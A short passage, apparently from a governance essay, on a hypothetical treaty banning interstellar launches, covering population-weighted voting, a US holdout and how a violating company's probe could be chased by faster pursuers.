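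No single country could block that release. If every country joined, India, the most populous, would have about 18 per cent of the population, just too little to block a vote even in the first 20 years. India and China together have about 35 per cent, so they could block it for 40 years but no longer. A country that wanted to launch immediately would gain nothing by wrecking the talks, because the ban would continue.

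The United States is the difficult holdout, because it has about 4 per cent of the world's population but may soon have 99 per cent of its launch capacity. Forethought gave it 52 per cent of the votes in the AGI treaty to make the plan politically feasible, and American negotiators might demand something similar here. Under the sample clause, the United States would stay only if its guaranteed share was worth more to it than racing.

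Suppose a company violates the moratorium by sending a probe to the nearest star at half the speed of light, and inspectors discover this a year later. A pursuer at 99 per cent of light speed could leave up to about four years after the probe and still arrive first, so the key-holders have roughly three years to check the evidence and act. They cannot profit from a false accusation, because anything the pursuer reaches stays common property. But if nobody has yet built a reliable guardian, the key-holders must either send an unsupervised settler of their own or give up the star.

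If the probe had left at 90 per cent of light speed, they would have needed to respond within five months, and the star would already have been lost by the time they noticed. They could still have sent probes to nearby stars and tried to arrive before the violator's machines had built enough industry to move on.
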